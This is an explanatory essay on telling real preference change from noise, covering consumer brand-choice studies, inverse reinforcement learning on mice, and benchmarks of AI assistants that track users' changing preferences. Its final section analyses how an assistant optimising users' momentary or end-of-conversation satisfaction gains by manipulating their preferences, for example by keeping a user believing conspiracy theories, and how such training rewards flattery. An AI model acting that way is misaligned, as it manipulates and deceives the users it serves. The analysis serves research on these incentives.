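A household's first recorded purchase is rarely its first, so the analyst usually doesn't know what the household bought before. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019) showed in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction* that the usual ways of handling this gap give badly wrong estimates of h.

One shortcut is to assume that no brand had an advantage from an earlier purchase when the record began. This attributes the first purchase entirely to lasting preferences and underestimates h. Dubé and colleagues took this approach in their 2009 study. Another shortcut is to use the first purchase only as the starting value for the last brand bought, and to assume that the household chose that brand by chance. This overestimates h, because a household that has always loved Parkay margarine then looks as if it keeps buying Parkay because it happened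 to buy it before.

In their correction, Simonov and colleagues use each household's preferences and the usual pattern of prices to work out which brand it probably bought before the record began. The table shows their estimates of the average h. In the simulation, 2,000 artificial households made 30 shopping trips each, and the true average h was 1.

| Treatment of the earlier purchase | Simulation | Margarine, 1993–1995 | Margarine, 2006–2011 |
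|---|---|---|---|
| No effect on the first recorded choice | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Known, but treated as an accident | 3.04 | 3.10 | 2.64 |
| Depends on the household's preferences | 1.07 | 1.14 | 1.03 |

The middle column uses the same 429 households as the 2009 study. Under the three estimates, a household that likes two brands equally would buy the same one again 66%, 96% or 76% of the time. Simonov and colleagues describe the bias as a factor of 2 to 2.5, but the shortcuts in this column are wrong by factors of about 1.7 and 2.7.

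Longer records reduce the problem slowly, because many households rarely switch. In the simulation, 45% of households never changed brand in 30 trips. Even with 100 purchases per household, the first shortcut in the table still gave 0.96. But when the simulated households had no state dependence, both shortcuts gave estimates close to zero. Both estimates are well above zero for margarine, so the starting conditions alone do not explain the apparent habit.

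The correction assumes that each household had settled into a long-run pattern of purchases before the record began. This assumption is reasonable for people with stable preferences and a familiar product, but it fails if preferences drift.

### Bottled water before a hurricane

In *Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice*, Levine and Seiler (2022) studied what happens when people switch brands because their usual one has run out. People stock up on bottled water when a hurricane is coming, so some shoppers have to buy whatever is left. The study covers 14 hurricanes between 2006 and 2017. Its main analysis follows 2,201 households that regularly bought bottled water, lived in counties where people were preparing for a storm, and bought water in the week of the storm or the week after.

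Levine and Seiler had no direct records of empty shelves, so they inferred shortages from the timing of purchases. Spending on water jumped in the week before the storm week, but brand switching began only in the storm week, when the share of brands new to the household rose from about 20% to 30%. If people preferred different water for emergencies, they should have started switching as soon as they started stocking up.

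The test compares a household's last purchase before the shortage with its first purchase afterwards, ignoring purchases during the shortage. A household with fixed preferences and no state dependence should repeat its earlier choice as often as usual. This holds no matter how preferences differ between households, so the test doesn't require modelling those differences or correcting for earlier purchases.

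The 1,430 households that bought water before, during and soon after the storm chose the same brand as in their previous purchase 66.1% of the time before the storm and 60.0% during it. Afterwards they went straight back to their earlier pattern, with 68.2% of choices matching the last purchase before the storm. That is 2.1 percentage points above the rate before the storm, but the standard error is 1.3, so the difference could be chance.

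The same result is evidence against rapid preference drift. If tastes had changed noticeably from week to week, purchases before and after the storm would have matched less often than consecutive purchases, even for households that found their usual brand on the shelf.

Levine and Seiler then fitted the standard model, with Simonov and colleagues' correction, to a separate sample of 272 households that bought bottled water. It gave an average h of 1.23, compared with 0.99 for margarine. They used the fitted model to simulate a shortage that caused as much switching as the real ones. The table shows the predicted change in the rate of matching after the shortage, and the actual change relative to a comparison group built from households elsewhere.

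| Time after the storm | Change predicted by the standard model (points) | Actual change (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second week | −9.0 | +0.1 | −4.0 to +4.1 |
| Third week | −5.3 | +0.1 | −3.2 to +4.2 |
| Fourth week | −2.6 | +1.7 | −1.9 to +5.5 |
| Fifth week | −1.8 | +2.2 | −1.6 to +5.9 |
| All four weeks | −4.6 | +1.0 | −1.0 to +3.3 |

Every prediction lies outside the interval for the actual change. The data are therefore inconsistent with state dependence as strong as the standard model implies, but a much weaker effect could have gone unnoticed. The shortages caused only a little extra switching, equivalent to about 87 of the 1,430 households.

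### Why the two methods disagree

Water may differ from margarine and orange juice because many people can hardly taste the difference between brands of water, so drinking a new one may do little to change their preferences. This could explain why margarine has real state dependence and water does not, but not why two methods disagree about water, since the standard model found strong state dependence for water as well. Levine and Seiler looked at other products, but hurricanes caused less switching there or affected too few households in the data.

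A better explanation is what made people switch brands. Shops often combine discounts with advertising or better shelf placement, which may continue after the discount ends. People would then keep buying the brand for reasons unrelated to their last purchase. Dubé and colleagues' data on displays count somewhat against this for orange juice, since their estimate of h stayed about the same when they accounted for displays, but they had no comparable data on advertising outside the shop. When a hurricane limits which brands are in stock, it is unlikely to coincide with a campaign for the brands that remain.

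The standard model also depends on more assumptions, about how preferences vary between households, how taste shocks are distributed and what each household bought before the record began. An error in any of these assumptions can look like state dependence.

Alternatively, both results could be right if *choosing* a brand changes preferences but consuming it does not. A shopper who takes the last bottles on the shelf has not really chosen them, whereas one who picks a discounted juice has turned down another brand. Some laboratory experiments suggest that choices change preferences, but the results conflict. This explanation also would not account for why people buy a discounted brand again if they know they bought it only for the price.

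Storm purchases could also be too unusual to affect ordinary habits. Households bought about 20% more water than normal in the storm week and may have stored some of it. But Levine and Seiler found the same quick return among households that bought less than the median amount, and people had not switched to especially cheap or obscure brands. They also mention a study of an earthquake in Chile that damaged the factories of two leading beer brands. Those brands were unavailable for several weeks and had lower market shares afterwards. A long interruption may therefore change what people buy even if a single purchase does not.

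For bottled water, the hurricane study is the more convincing of the two because it relies on fewer assumptions and the standard model failed a direct test. The estimates for margarine and orange juice have not been tested this way, and they come from the method that failed for water, so they are weak evidence that buying a product changes how much people value it.

### Mice in a maze

Neuroscientists also have to infer animals' goals from behaviour. Rosenberg and colleagues recorded mice in a dark maze with 127 locations, and several teams have analysed these records. Two groups of ten mice moved about freely for seven hours. The mice in one group were thirsty because the experimenters had restricted their water, and they could drink from a port at the end of one passage. The other group had free access to water beforehand and no port in the maze.

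Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let rewards vary smoothly. The reward for being at location s at time t is

r_t(s) = Σ_k w_kt · m_k(s)

Each map m_k gives every location a fixed reward, and the weight w_kt is how much that map matters at time t. The weights follow a random walk, so they can change only gradually. The mice choose their moves by the Boltzmann rule. The weights also absorb β, so a mouse that became careless would look like one that had lost interest in everything.

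Ashwood and colleagues judged models by how well they predicted journeys not used in fitting, and compared theirs with random movement and with models that had one fixed map. For the thirsty mice they recovered a "water" map and a "home" map, and for the other group they also found an "explore" map. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) describes Ashwood and colleagues' method as the best then available for predicting animal behaviour.

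Zhu and colleagues instead assumed that a mouse switches abruptly between a few goals, each with its own fixed rewards, and that the chance of a switch depends only on the current goal. They took about 200 journeys from each group, fitted both kinds of model to four fifths of them, and tested the models on the rest. The switching model predicted the test journeys better in both groups. It also did better on a measure that penalises extra parameters, and the version with two goals scored best. The thirsty mice usually began with a goal that led them straight to the water, then changed to one that led them back to the entrance, and seldom changed back.

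Zhu and colleagues conclude that step-like changes describe the mice better than smooth ones, but the models they compared also differ in other ways. In their simulations, their method predicted better even when both models had only one goal, because it calculates rewards more accurately. The smooth model also applies the same weights at the same moment of every journey, while the switching model allows the change to come at a different time in each journey. If some mice reach the water sooner than others, this flexibility would improve the switching model's predictions even if thirst faded gradually.

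Another experiment in the same paper shows how exploration can look like a change in goals when these models are used. Nine thirsty mice chose repeatedly between two spouts, only one of which gave water. Once a mouse was choosing correctly at least 75% of the time, the experimenters moved the water to the other spout. Zhu and colleagues fitted three goals, which they named "exploitation", "disengaged" and "exploration". The mice chose correctly 86% of the time under "exploitation", 64% under "disengaged" and 56% under "exploration". The "exploration" goal appeared mainly just after the water moved.

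These mice presumably wanted water throughout, but their knowledge of its location changed, and perhaps their attention did too. Because the model explains all behaviour by rewards and Boltzmann noise, it has to give exploration its own reward function. The names are useful descriptions of behaviour, but not evidence that the mice valued different things.

#### Switches that depend on the past

A mouse that has just drunk is more likely to head home than one that has not, so the chance that it switches goals should depend on what it has already done. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) added a short window of recent history to a switching model, which then outperformed models without one. In May 2026, the *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* replaced this window with a small neural network that summarises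 the whole journey so far and gives a probability for each goal.

The 2026 paper divided the thirsty mice's records into 238 stretches of 500 steps and tested each model on stretches not used to fit it. Its three-goal model had an average log-likelihood of −0.65, compared with −0.73 for Ke and colleagues' model and −0.87 for a model with a single fixed reward. If these are averages per step, the models gave the mouse's actual move a typical probability of 52%, 48% and 42%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves.

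The lead over Ke and colleagues' model may be partly artificial. As the paper describes it, the network's input includes the mouse's current move, so the goal it assigns already reflects the move the model is supposed to predict. The score also kept improving as the researchers added goals, up to the maximum of six they tried, but they chose three partly because these were easy to interpret as water, home and exploration.

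The same method divided recordings of people operating a robot arm into phases of approaching, grasping, carrying and idling. Someone who moves a cup across a table goes through several of these, but wants the same thing all along.

### A fixed reward that includes thirst

The fixed reward in these comparisons depends only on where the mouse is. A fairer comparison would use a fixed reward that also depends on the mouse's condition, so that water is worth a lot to a thirsty mouse and little to one that has just drunk. The mouse's preferences would then stay the same while its circumstances changed.

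Such a reward could fit as well as the switching models. Suppose the mouse's history x_t determines its current goal z(x_t). A single function

R(s, x_t) = r_z(x_t)(s)

then gives the same reward at every step as the model with switching goals. If the history only makes some goals more likely than others, the fixed function also needs a part that the observer cannot see, such as how thirsty the mouse is. The two accounts predict exactly the same moves as long as the mouse plans in the same way under both.

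The port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so even a mouse that was just as thirsty after a drink would have had a reason to leave and come back later. A model that tracks only the mouse's location cannot represent this, so its failure is not evidence that the mouse's preferences changed.

Planning could separate the two accounts. The switching models calculate each move as if the current goal would last for ever. A mouse with a fixed reward that depends on thirst could anticipate becoming thirsty, and might set off for a distant port before it needed to drink. None of these papers tested such a model using measurements of thirst or fatigue. Comparing the two groups of mice does not settle the question either, because they differed both in thirst and in whether the maze contained water.

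Measurements inside the animal can partly check inferred rewards. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred rewards from the behaviour of mice exploring an open arena, then compared them with recorded levels of dopamine, a brain chemical that carries reward-related signals. The correlation was about 0.3, so the inferred rewards accounted for roughly 9% of the variation in dopamine. This suggests they reflect something real in the brain, but a reward that changes with thirst could produce the same correlation whether or not the animal's underlying preferences changed.

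Experimenters could test the thirst explanation more directly by giving some mice a drink just before they enter the maze. If the mice have a fixed reward that depends on thirst, these mice should behave from the start like mice that have already found the port. Making them thirsty again should send them back to the water. If they were thirsty and knew where the water was but ignored it, that would be much better evidence that their preferences had changed.

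## Tests of AI assistants on users whose preferences change

Studies of mice or households have no record of exactly when preferences changed. Researchers who test AI assistants usually avoid this problem by simulating the user. They decide in advance what the user wants and when that changes, so they can count how often an assistant misses a real change and how often it wrongly infers one.

### Missed changes and false ones

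*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) simulated 480 users with five conversations each. A program set each user's preferences and the timing of any change, and language models wrote the dialogue. In one conversation the user's preferences stayed the same. In another they changed suddenly, gradually, back and forth between two earlier preferences, or only in one setting, such as wanting brief answers only in meetings. A third conversation contained sarcasm, typos and weak hints, which the assistant should not treat as changes. In a fourth, someone else had planted false claims about the user in material the assistant read. In the fifth, the user's wishes conflicted with safety rules.

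The table gives results for 96 users held out of training. The first column of figures shows how often the assistant's replies followed a real change, and the second shows how often it stored a joke, typo or weak hint as a preference.

| How the assistant remembers | Real changes followed | Non-changes stored |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the newest statements | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| Reads the full history | 73.4% | 31.5% |
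| Replaces an old preference when a new statement contradicts it | 81.5% | 24.1% |
| Accepts changes only from the user's own messages | 74.1% | 19.6% |
| Trained network with a single layer of memory | 82.1% | 12.4% |
| CAPTURE, the researchers' own system | 83.5% | 8.9% |

The assistant that favours new statements follows the most changes, but it also stores two fifths of the non-changes. In the first column, it leads CAPTURE by about three of the 132 real changes in the test. Most of the changes CAPTURE missed were only hinted at by the user.

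CAPTURE separates lasting preferences from passing ones by reducing its confidence in them at different rates. After t days without further support, its confidence in a stored preference is multiplied by exp(−γt), where γ is 0.01 for lasting preferences, 0.1 for those tied to a context and 0.5 for momentary goals. After nine days, 91%, 41% and 1% of the confidence remains, respectively. The system also requires repeated statements before it replaces a lasting preference. The researchers chose the three rates by hand. When they let the system learn the rates instead, all three moved towards 0.08 and the system followed 3.1 percentage points fewer real changes. The distinction between lasting and passing preferences is therefore partly an assumption built into the system, much like the restrictions on planners in the proofs.

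CAPTURE can also narrow a preference to one setting instead of replacing it. It did this 71% of the time when a user wanted different things in different settings. The assistant that replaces contradicted preferences did so 4% of the time, because its memory has no way to record that both preferences hold.

Most of CAPTURE's advantage comes from training on labelled examples, since the trained network in the table had the same labels and did nearly as well. The same program produced those labels and the test. On another group's benchmark of 360 simulated users, CAPTURE revised preferences correctly 78% of the time, and the assistant that favours new statements did so 79% of the time. CAPTURE did better at resolving contradictions, by 72% to 58%.

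### Recognising a change and acting on it

An assistant can notice that a preference has changed and still act on the old one. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* with 250 simulated users in five languages, each of whom talks to an assistant over 10 to 14 sessions. A script records the old preference, the new one, the session after which the preference changes, and how openly the user signals the change. Some users make the change obvious, while others only mention a detail, such as having read most of a book before six that morning. About a tenth of the users are controls whose preferences never change.

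At each turn the researchers class the relevant preference as established, uncertain or revised. They had first asked real people which replies they preferred in 500 sample dialogues. When a preference was established, people wanted the assistant to act on it 90% of the time. When it was uncertain, they usually wanted the assistant to ask, confirm or offer options. When it was revised, those replies were also acceptable, and so was openly dropping the old preference. Checking an established preference and acting on a revised one therefore count as opposite errors.

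The table shows how often eight language models used an acceptable approach, on average.

| Task | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a reply | 83% | 37% | 48% |
| Pick one of four replies, two of them acceptable | 90% | 82% | 84% |
| Write a reply after being told which approach to use | 96% | 93% | 94% |

The models could usually recognise a good reply and could write one on request, but without such a request they acted on the old preference in 52% of their replies after the user revised it. Telling them which preferences were established, uncertain or revised changed their scores by less than one percentage point, so a low score on this test is poor evidence that a model failed to detect the change. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and newer ones may do better.

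An assistant that detects nothing can also get a high overall score. If it asked for confirmation every time, it would be right on every uncertain and revised turn and wrong on every established one. Its average across the three classes would be 67%, higher than all of the eight models except GPT-5.4, which averaged 73%. If every turn counted equally, the assistant that always asks would beat GPT-5.4 by 77% to about 70%, because only 23% of the turns involve an established preference.

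Dey and colleagues found the same trade-off when they added worked examples to the prompts. The score for revised preferences rose by 4.7 points and the score for established ones fell by 3.4, so the models had mostly become more cautious. The researchers do not report separate scores for open and hidden changes. They also do not report separate scores for the control group, whose preferences never changed, so the results do not yet show how often assistants wrongly detect a change.

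### Preferences that expire

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) started from more than a million real actions on social media instead of a script. Its 200 users are still partly artificial because an earlier project, to protect privacy, had drawn each user's history from the pooled histories of about ten people with similar interests. Each history covers 30 days. A language model then proposed preferences that might explain the actions, and the researchers kept those with enough support.

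They found 1,554 sustained patterns of interest, each for one user and one category. In 77% the user kept returning to the category, in 13% the interest faded, in 8% it grew, and 1% were short bursts. These figures are a poor guide to how often people's preferences change. Limiting the analysis to sustained patterns probably left out many bursts, and a month is too short to show that a change will last. An interest could also fade because the people in the pool who shared it were less active later in the month, or because the platform stopped showing that kind of post.

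Whether a preference counts as long-term or short-term depends heavily on repetition. A "like" earns one point and watching a video to the end earns half a point. A preference counts as long-term at 20 points if the evidence is explicit, such as likes, or 50 if it is implicit, such as viewing. It counts as short-term at only 3. Someone who cares deeply about a subject that rarely appears in their feed could fall short of the long-term threshold.

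In one test, the assistant answers a question after a short-term preference has expired, and a language model judges whether the answer still relies on that preference. In another, the assistant ranks posts before and after the expiry, so it has to use the preference and then drop it. The ranking score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the right posts are nearer the top. The table compares four ways of giving GPT-5.5 access to the user's history.

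| Access to the history | Replies after expiry | Ranking before and after expiry |
|---|---|---|
| A written summary that the model keeps up to date | 80% | 46 |
| The full history | 73% | 56 |
| Searching through files | 66–68% | 60 |
| Retrieving stored facts that resemble the question | 57% | 58 |

When the assistant was given retrieved facts, 51% of replies relied on the expired preference, compared with 26% when it was given the written summary. A stored fact can be out of date even if it closely matches the question. In typical failures, the assistant brought up a cruise the user was no longer planning or Spanish they no longer practised.

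However, the written summary came last on the ranking test. It may avoid expired preferences partly because it leaves out detail, which would also make it less useful while a preference is active. The comparison is only suggestive, because the first test involves answering questions and the other involves ranking posts. But an assistant with no memory would never act on an expired preference, so the first test needs to be read alongside one that rewards using active preferences.

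### When only some users change

*PEARL* measures the downside of adapting when only some users' preferences change. It uses real ratings that 1,500 people gave to answers from 21 language models, and simulates changed preferences by inverting some users' ratings. The learning system first trains on the original ratings. It then repeatedly picks one of four answers and receives only the user's rating of that answer.

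The system keeps a running average of its recent prediction errors for each user:

new average = 0.3 × old average + 0.7 × latest error

When this average is high, the system tries more answers whose ratings are uncertain. Suppose its errors for a user are normally 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and one careless rating produces an error of 0.5. The average jumps to 0.38, then falls to 0.18 and 0.13 if the next two errors are normal. A real change in taste begins with the same jump, but the errors stay high. The system therefore reacts immediately to both noise and real change, and relies on later ratings to correct a false alarm.

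It also lowers its confidence about the features involved whenever an error exceeds the running average, which happens in about 40% of interactions. Random errors would often exceed their own average too, so this step alone does not detect change.

The table shows the average rating of the chosen answers after ten passes through the data.

| Users whose ratings were inverted | PEARL | Keeps learning but doesn't explore | Stops learning |
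|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | 0.684 | 0.664 |
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.631 | 0.604 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.601 | 0.541 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.621 | 0.480 |

On average, PEARL does almost as well as the method without exploration when nobody's preferences change, and better when many people's do, but some users do worse with it. When half the users changed, regret for those who had changed was 0.227 with PEARL and 0.355 without exploration. For those who had not changed, it was 0.240 with PEARL and 0.190 without. On these figures, stable users got worse answers because the system was adapting to other people. The paper says elsewhere that the two methods perform similarly for unchanged users, but that is inconsistent with the overall gap of 0.04 in the table, which these regret figures match.

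The benefit of exploring also took time to appear. After one pass through the data, when 25% of users had changed preferences, the system that didn't explore was ahead by 0.013. A single pass contains only two or three choices per user, and a real assistant cannot replay the same choices ten times.

Inverting the ratings is also a crude change. *PEARL* itself gives the example of a user who comes to prefer detailed answers to concise ones but values accuracy as much as before. Inverting this user's ratings could make the least accurate answers their favourites.

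### Asking the user

An assistant can sometimes settle the matter by asking. CAPTURE has six options when a statement seems to conflict with a stored preference, and it asks the user when none of them is clearly best. It was set to ask at most about once every twelve turns. Without questions, the share of real changes it followed fell by 3.6 percentage points. Letting the assistant that replaces contradicted preferences ask equally often raised its share from 81.5% to 82.4%. The difference may be due to when each assistant asks. 79% of CAPTURE's questions came at moments labelled as calling for one, compared with 56% of the other assistant's.

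Asking therefore helped in both direct comparisons, though not by much, and both used simulated users who mostly knew what they wanted. Their answers were right 92% of the time. Hossain and colleagues also prove a rule for when to ask, if the assistant will simply act on the answer. A question is worthwhile when

e > κ + ε

where e is the chance that the assistant's best guess is wrong, κ is the cost of asking as a fraction of the cost of a mistake, and ε is the chance that the answer is wrong. If ε is 0.08 and asking is a tenth as bad as a mistake, the assistant should ask whenever its guess has more than an 18% chance of being wrong.

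The rule assumes that answers are equally reliable whether or not the change is real. This may not hold, because a user who is giving in to temptation may sincerely say that their tastes have changed, while a user whose tastes really have changed has less reason to deny it.

Some users also apparently want a direct answer even when the assistant has good reason to ask about their preferences. In Dey and colleagues' test, the models replied mainly with an open question 18% of the time when a preference was uncertain and 21% when it had been revised, compared with 7% when it was established. GPT-5.4 chose an acceptable approach to uncertain preferences more often than any other model, 62% of the time, but the simulated users accepted only 52% of its replies. They accepted 66% of the replies from Claude Opus 4.7, which chose an acceptable approach 45% of the time.

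### Changes that exist because a script says so

The conversation may not support the answer that the script defines as correct. In one of Dey and colleagues' examples, a woman who normally books three-star hotels says that for a reunion weekend "we might push the boat out a bit", and that she hasn't decided. In the next session she asks for a planning checklist. By then her scripted preference has changed to four-star hotels, so a reply that budgets for three stars counts as an error. But an observer could reasonably think that she wants a better hotel only for this occasion and will go back to three stars afterwards.

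To check whether the scripted answers in Hossain and colleagues' test were reasonable, three annotators who had not helped to build it labelled 720 moments without seeing the program's labels. Their agreed view of what the assistant should do matched the program's label 84% of the time. In the other 16%, an assistant could lose marks for doing what the annotators thought was right.

The script also determines how common changes are. In the same test, one conversation in five contains a real change, always starting between the fifth and twelfth turn, and a trained system could learn to expect this. CAPTURE stored 88% of real changes and 9% of non-changes. At those rates, 91% of the changes it stores will be real if half of all apparent changes are real, but only 34% will be if one in twenty is. A test with many scripted changes can therefore make an assistant look much more trustworthy than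 it would be with people whose preferences rarely change.

Scripted users lack much of what makes real people's preferences hard to infer. A simulated user has a definite preference at every moment, specified by the program. Some people in the earlier experiments were still learning what they liked, made choices that varied within a minute, or planned to eat fruit and then took chocolate. An assistant could do well in all these tests without being able to distinguish any of those people from someone whose preferences had changed.

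### What people can say about their own preferences

Hossain and colleagues also collected conversations from 40 real people, who used an assistant for four to six sessions over two to three weeks. After each session, software listed the preferences it had found, and participants labelled each one as genuine, temporary, context-specific or incorrect. The researchers then replayed the conversations to each system. Against an assistant that did not personalise, CAPTURE won 67.5% of comparisons between replies, and the assistant that replaces contradicted preferences won 63.0%. Participants rated the two systems' replies 4.1 and 3.8 out of 5, respectively.

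These results suggest that CAPTURE is somewhat more useful to real people, but they do not show how often it mistook a temporary preference for a lasting one, because the researchers did not break down the errors by label. When CAPTURE asked a question during the replay, the answer it received was the participant's own label, so the replay did not test how it handles mistaken or careless replies.

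The labels are good evidence about things participants know but observation would not reliably reveal, such as whether the software misread a joke or whether they wanted a short answer only because they were in a hurry. But calling a preference "genuine" is partly a prediction that it will last, which a study of two to three weeks cannot test. Asking the same people again six months later would begin to test it. The labels also cover only the preferences the software found, not the changes it overlooked.

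People can also be wrong about their present preferences. In the card-trick experiment, participants explained why they liked a face they had not chosen. *PEARL* offers some indirect evidence from people who said how much they valued qualities such as helpfulness and creativity before rating AI answers. If those statements describe how people rate answers, inverting someone's ratings should mislead the learning system more when that person said they cared strongly about a quality. The expected pattern appeared for five of the eight qualities, but it was weak, with the highest correlation being 0.18, for helpfulness. There was no sign of it for creativity, and the correlation for "values" was slightly negative. People's stated preferences are therefore related to their ratings, but too loosely to serve as the true answer in a test.

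### Drift scores

Recommender systems have far more users than researchers could interview, so researchers sometimes calculate a drift score from behaviour alone. One score, from a July 2026 study, adds the variance of a user's ratings to the share of items that are new to the user. Noise can raise the variance, and exploration can raise the share of new items, even if the user's preferences haven't changed.

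Suppose a user has always liked Thai food best but rates carelessly, giving 3 and 5 equally often. The variance of these ratings is 1. Trying somewhere new on four Fridays out of ten adds 0.4, for a score of 1.4. A second user's preference changes in June, and they switch from one familiar restaurant to another. They rate every meal 4 because they always order what they currently like, so their score is zero even though their preference changed and the first user's didn't.

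Variance also doesn't depend on the order of the ratings, but the earlier test on successive ratings uses that order to tell drift from noise. Detecting exploration needs a separate check, such as whether the user goes back to the old favourite after trying something new.

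## How each mistake changes what an assistant does

An assistant can mistake noise in a user's choices for a changed preference and stop serving a preference the user still has, or mistake a changed preference for noise and keep serving the old one. The random-walk model of weekly ratings shows how much each mistake reduces accuracy. Below, the error in each rating has a variance of 1.

### The cost in accuracy

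Suppose the assistant assumes that the user's taste drifts with a variance of 0.5 a week. It then settles into giving each new rating a weight of one half. If the taste is in fact fixed, the error in the assistant's estimate is

d_t = ½ · d_{t−1} + ½ · e_t

where e_t is the error in that week's rating. Once the variance V of d_t has settled, it is the same every week, so

V = ¼ · V + ¼

This gives V = 1/3, or about 0.33. More ratings don't reduce V, because the latest rating always makes up half of the estimate. An assistant that knew the taste was fixed would average all the ratings, and its squared error after n ratings would be 1/n, or about 0.03 after 30 ratings.

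Now suppose the taste really does drift with a variance q of 0.5, and the assistant averages everything. A movement in taste after week j makes the first j ratings out of date, so the average misses j/n of that movement. The squared error after n ratings is therefore

1/n + q · (1² + 2² + … + (n − 1)²) / n²

For 30 ratings, the squares add up to 8,555, so the error is 1/30 + 0.5 × 8,555/900, or about 4.8. The right model would have an error of 0.5.

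In this example, mistaking change for noise adds 4.3 to the squared error, while mistaking noise for change adds 0.3. The difference depends on how fast tastes drift and how long the record is. After 30 ratings, the two assistants would be equally accurate if the drift variance were 0.033. With slower drift, the assistant that averages everything does better, even though its model is wrong. After 300 ratings, the two would be equally accurate at a drift variance of 0.0033, because the average contains so many old ratings. The random walk also lets a taste drift without limit. If tastes tended to return to a usual level, the averaging assistant's error would eventually stop growing.

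Squared error matters to the user only when it leads to a bad choice. Suppose the user rates how much better Thai food is than Italian each week, the true difference is 1 point, and the assistant orders whichever it thinks is better. While the user's taste stays fixed, the assistant that gives new ratings a weight of one half orders the wrong food about 4% of the time, losing about 0.04 points a week. If the preference reverses after 30 weeks, this assistant makes about two extra mistakes before it adjusts. The averaging assistant keeps ordering Thai for about another 30 weeks and loses about 30 points. The first assistant would need nearly 14 years of fixed tastes to lose as much by reacting to noise. This comparison assumes that the user can tolerate one wrong dinner and get the right one the next week. If the assistant reacts to a noisy rating by cancelling something the user can't get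 back, that one mistake could do more harm than months of slow adjustment.

*Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (Cha, 2025) simulates both mistakes in stylised hospital and energy problems. A decision-maker allocates resources according to priorities that drift and then jump, and an observer estimates those priorities from noisy records of the allocations. The table compares three ways of making the estimates. Decision regret is the total loss from acting on the estimates, and the last two columns show how much the estimates moved compared with the true priorities.

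| Observer's assumption | Decision regret, hospital | Decision regret, energy | Movement, hospital | Movement, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities never change | 2,480 | 3,447 | 0 | 0 |
| Each period is unrelated to the last | 1,917 | 2,998 | 58 times | 95 times |
| Priorities change, but unnecessary movement is unlikely | 1,215 | 2,503 | 0.96 times | 0.64 times |

In the hospital problem, the second observer's estimates were as close to the true priorities on average as the third observer's, but its decisions lost 58% more. Its estimates fluctuated far more than the priorities did, which the average did not reflect. Assuming no change was the worst policy in both problems, but the priorities always changed in this comparison, so it cannot show how much loss that assumption would avoid when they stay the same.

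Cha also tested how quickly a step-by-step method recovers from a jump. After the largest jump, it needed 146 steps in the hospital problem and had not recovered after 200 in the energy problem. One likely reason is that the method makes smaller updates as the record grows, in proportion to 1/√t, so the same signal moves it a tenth as far at step 100 as at step 1. An assistant that becomes more certain of its user's preferences over time would also adapt slowly when those preferences change.

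### When the assistant can cause the change

In these calculations the assistant only observes, but a real assistant also affects what its user comes to want. Carroll and colleagues represent this with a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, which has five parts:

- a set S of situations
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters
- a set A of actions the assistant can take
- a rule T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t), which gives the probability of the next situation and the next reward parameter
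- a reward function R_θ for each θ in Θ

Unlike in an ordinary decision process, actions in this model can change θ as well as the situation. The same event can be good under one θ and bad under another, and the model does not determine which θ to use when evaluating the assistant's actions, so the designer has to choose.

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to refuse unhealthy food, and later asks it for fast food. If the developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her, she stops worrying, and she really is satisfied with her fast food. Every test for preference drift would correctly detect that her preferences had changed. But the Alice who made the first request might be horrified by the result and consider it manipulation.

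In a simpler example with numbers, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob values being shown them at −100. Once he has seen them he becomes a believer and values them at +100, but he returns to his natural state whenever the assistant does nothing. If doing nothing is worth 0 and the assistant counts Bob's own evaluation at each moment, showing him conspiracies for H steps earns

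−100 + 100 · (H − 1) = 100 · (H − 2)

This is positive for any period longer than two steps, so the assistant turns Bob into a believer and keeps him one. It could know Bob's exact preferences throughout and still gain by changing them, because it judges its next actions by his new preferences. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions and a one-way change between them. If the best average reward after the change is higher than any available without it, an assistant that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

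They compare eight standards an assistant could use. The table applies each one to Bob, starting from his natural state.

| Whose evaluation counts | What the assistant does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Shows him conspiracies if it plans more than two steps ahead | Rewards the assistant for causing changes |
| Bob's at the end | Shows him conspiracies even if there is only one step | Ignores everything he objected to earlier |
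| Bob's at the start | Nothing | Holds him to his first wishes |
| Bob's as it would have been without the assistant | Nothing | Gives up on helping him to improve his preferences |
| Bob's at each moment, provided the assistant does not alter how his preferences develop | Nothing | Often rules out any useful action |
| Bob's at this moment, ignoring the future | Nothing | Makes the assistant less capable, and it may still influence him |
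| That of one version of Bob chosen as correct | Depends on the version | Somebody has to choose |
| Every possible Bob's, each of whom must do at least as well as under inaction | Nothing | Often rules out any useful action |

Carroll and colleagues argue that current systems resemble the first two rows. A recommender system trained on clicks uses the user's evaluation at each moment. Training a chatbot on people's judgements of finished answers is closer to using their evaluation at the end, and it rewards flattery if flattery improves those judgements.

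Planning only a few steps ahead can remove some of the incentive to influence a user, but it can also introduce other incentives. An assistant that looked only two steps ahead would gain nothing by influencing Bob. In another of their examples, clickbait pleases a user immediately but makes later recommendations less rewarding because the user loses trust in them. An assistant that considers only the next step chooses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead avoids it.

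### Holding people to old wishes

An assistant could avoid rewarding itself for changing Bob's preferences by treating every change as a lapse and serving his original ones. This works if he starts in his natural state. If he starts out believing in conspiracies, the assistant keeps showing them to him, and if he happens to reject them, it tries to make him believe again. Retraining the assistant on his current preferences may not help, because he will keep asking for conspiracies as long as the assistant keeps him believing in them.

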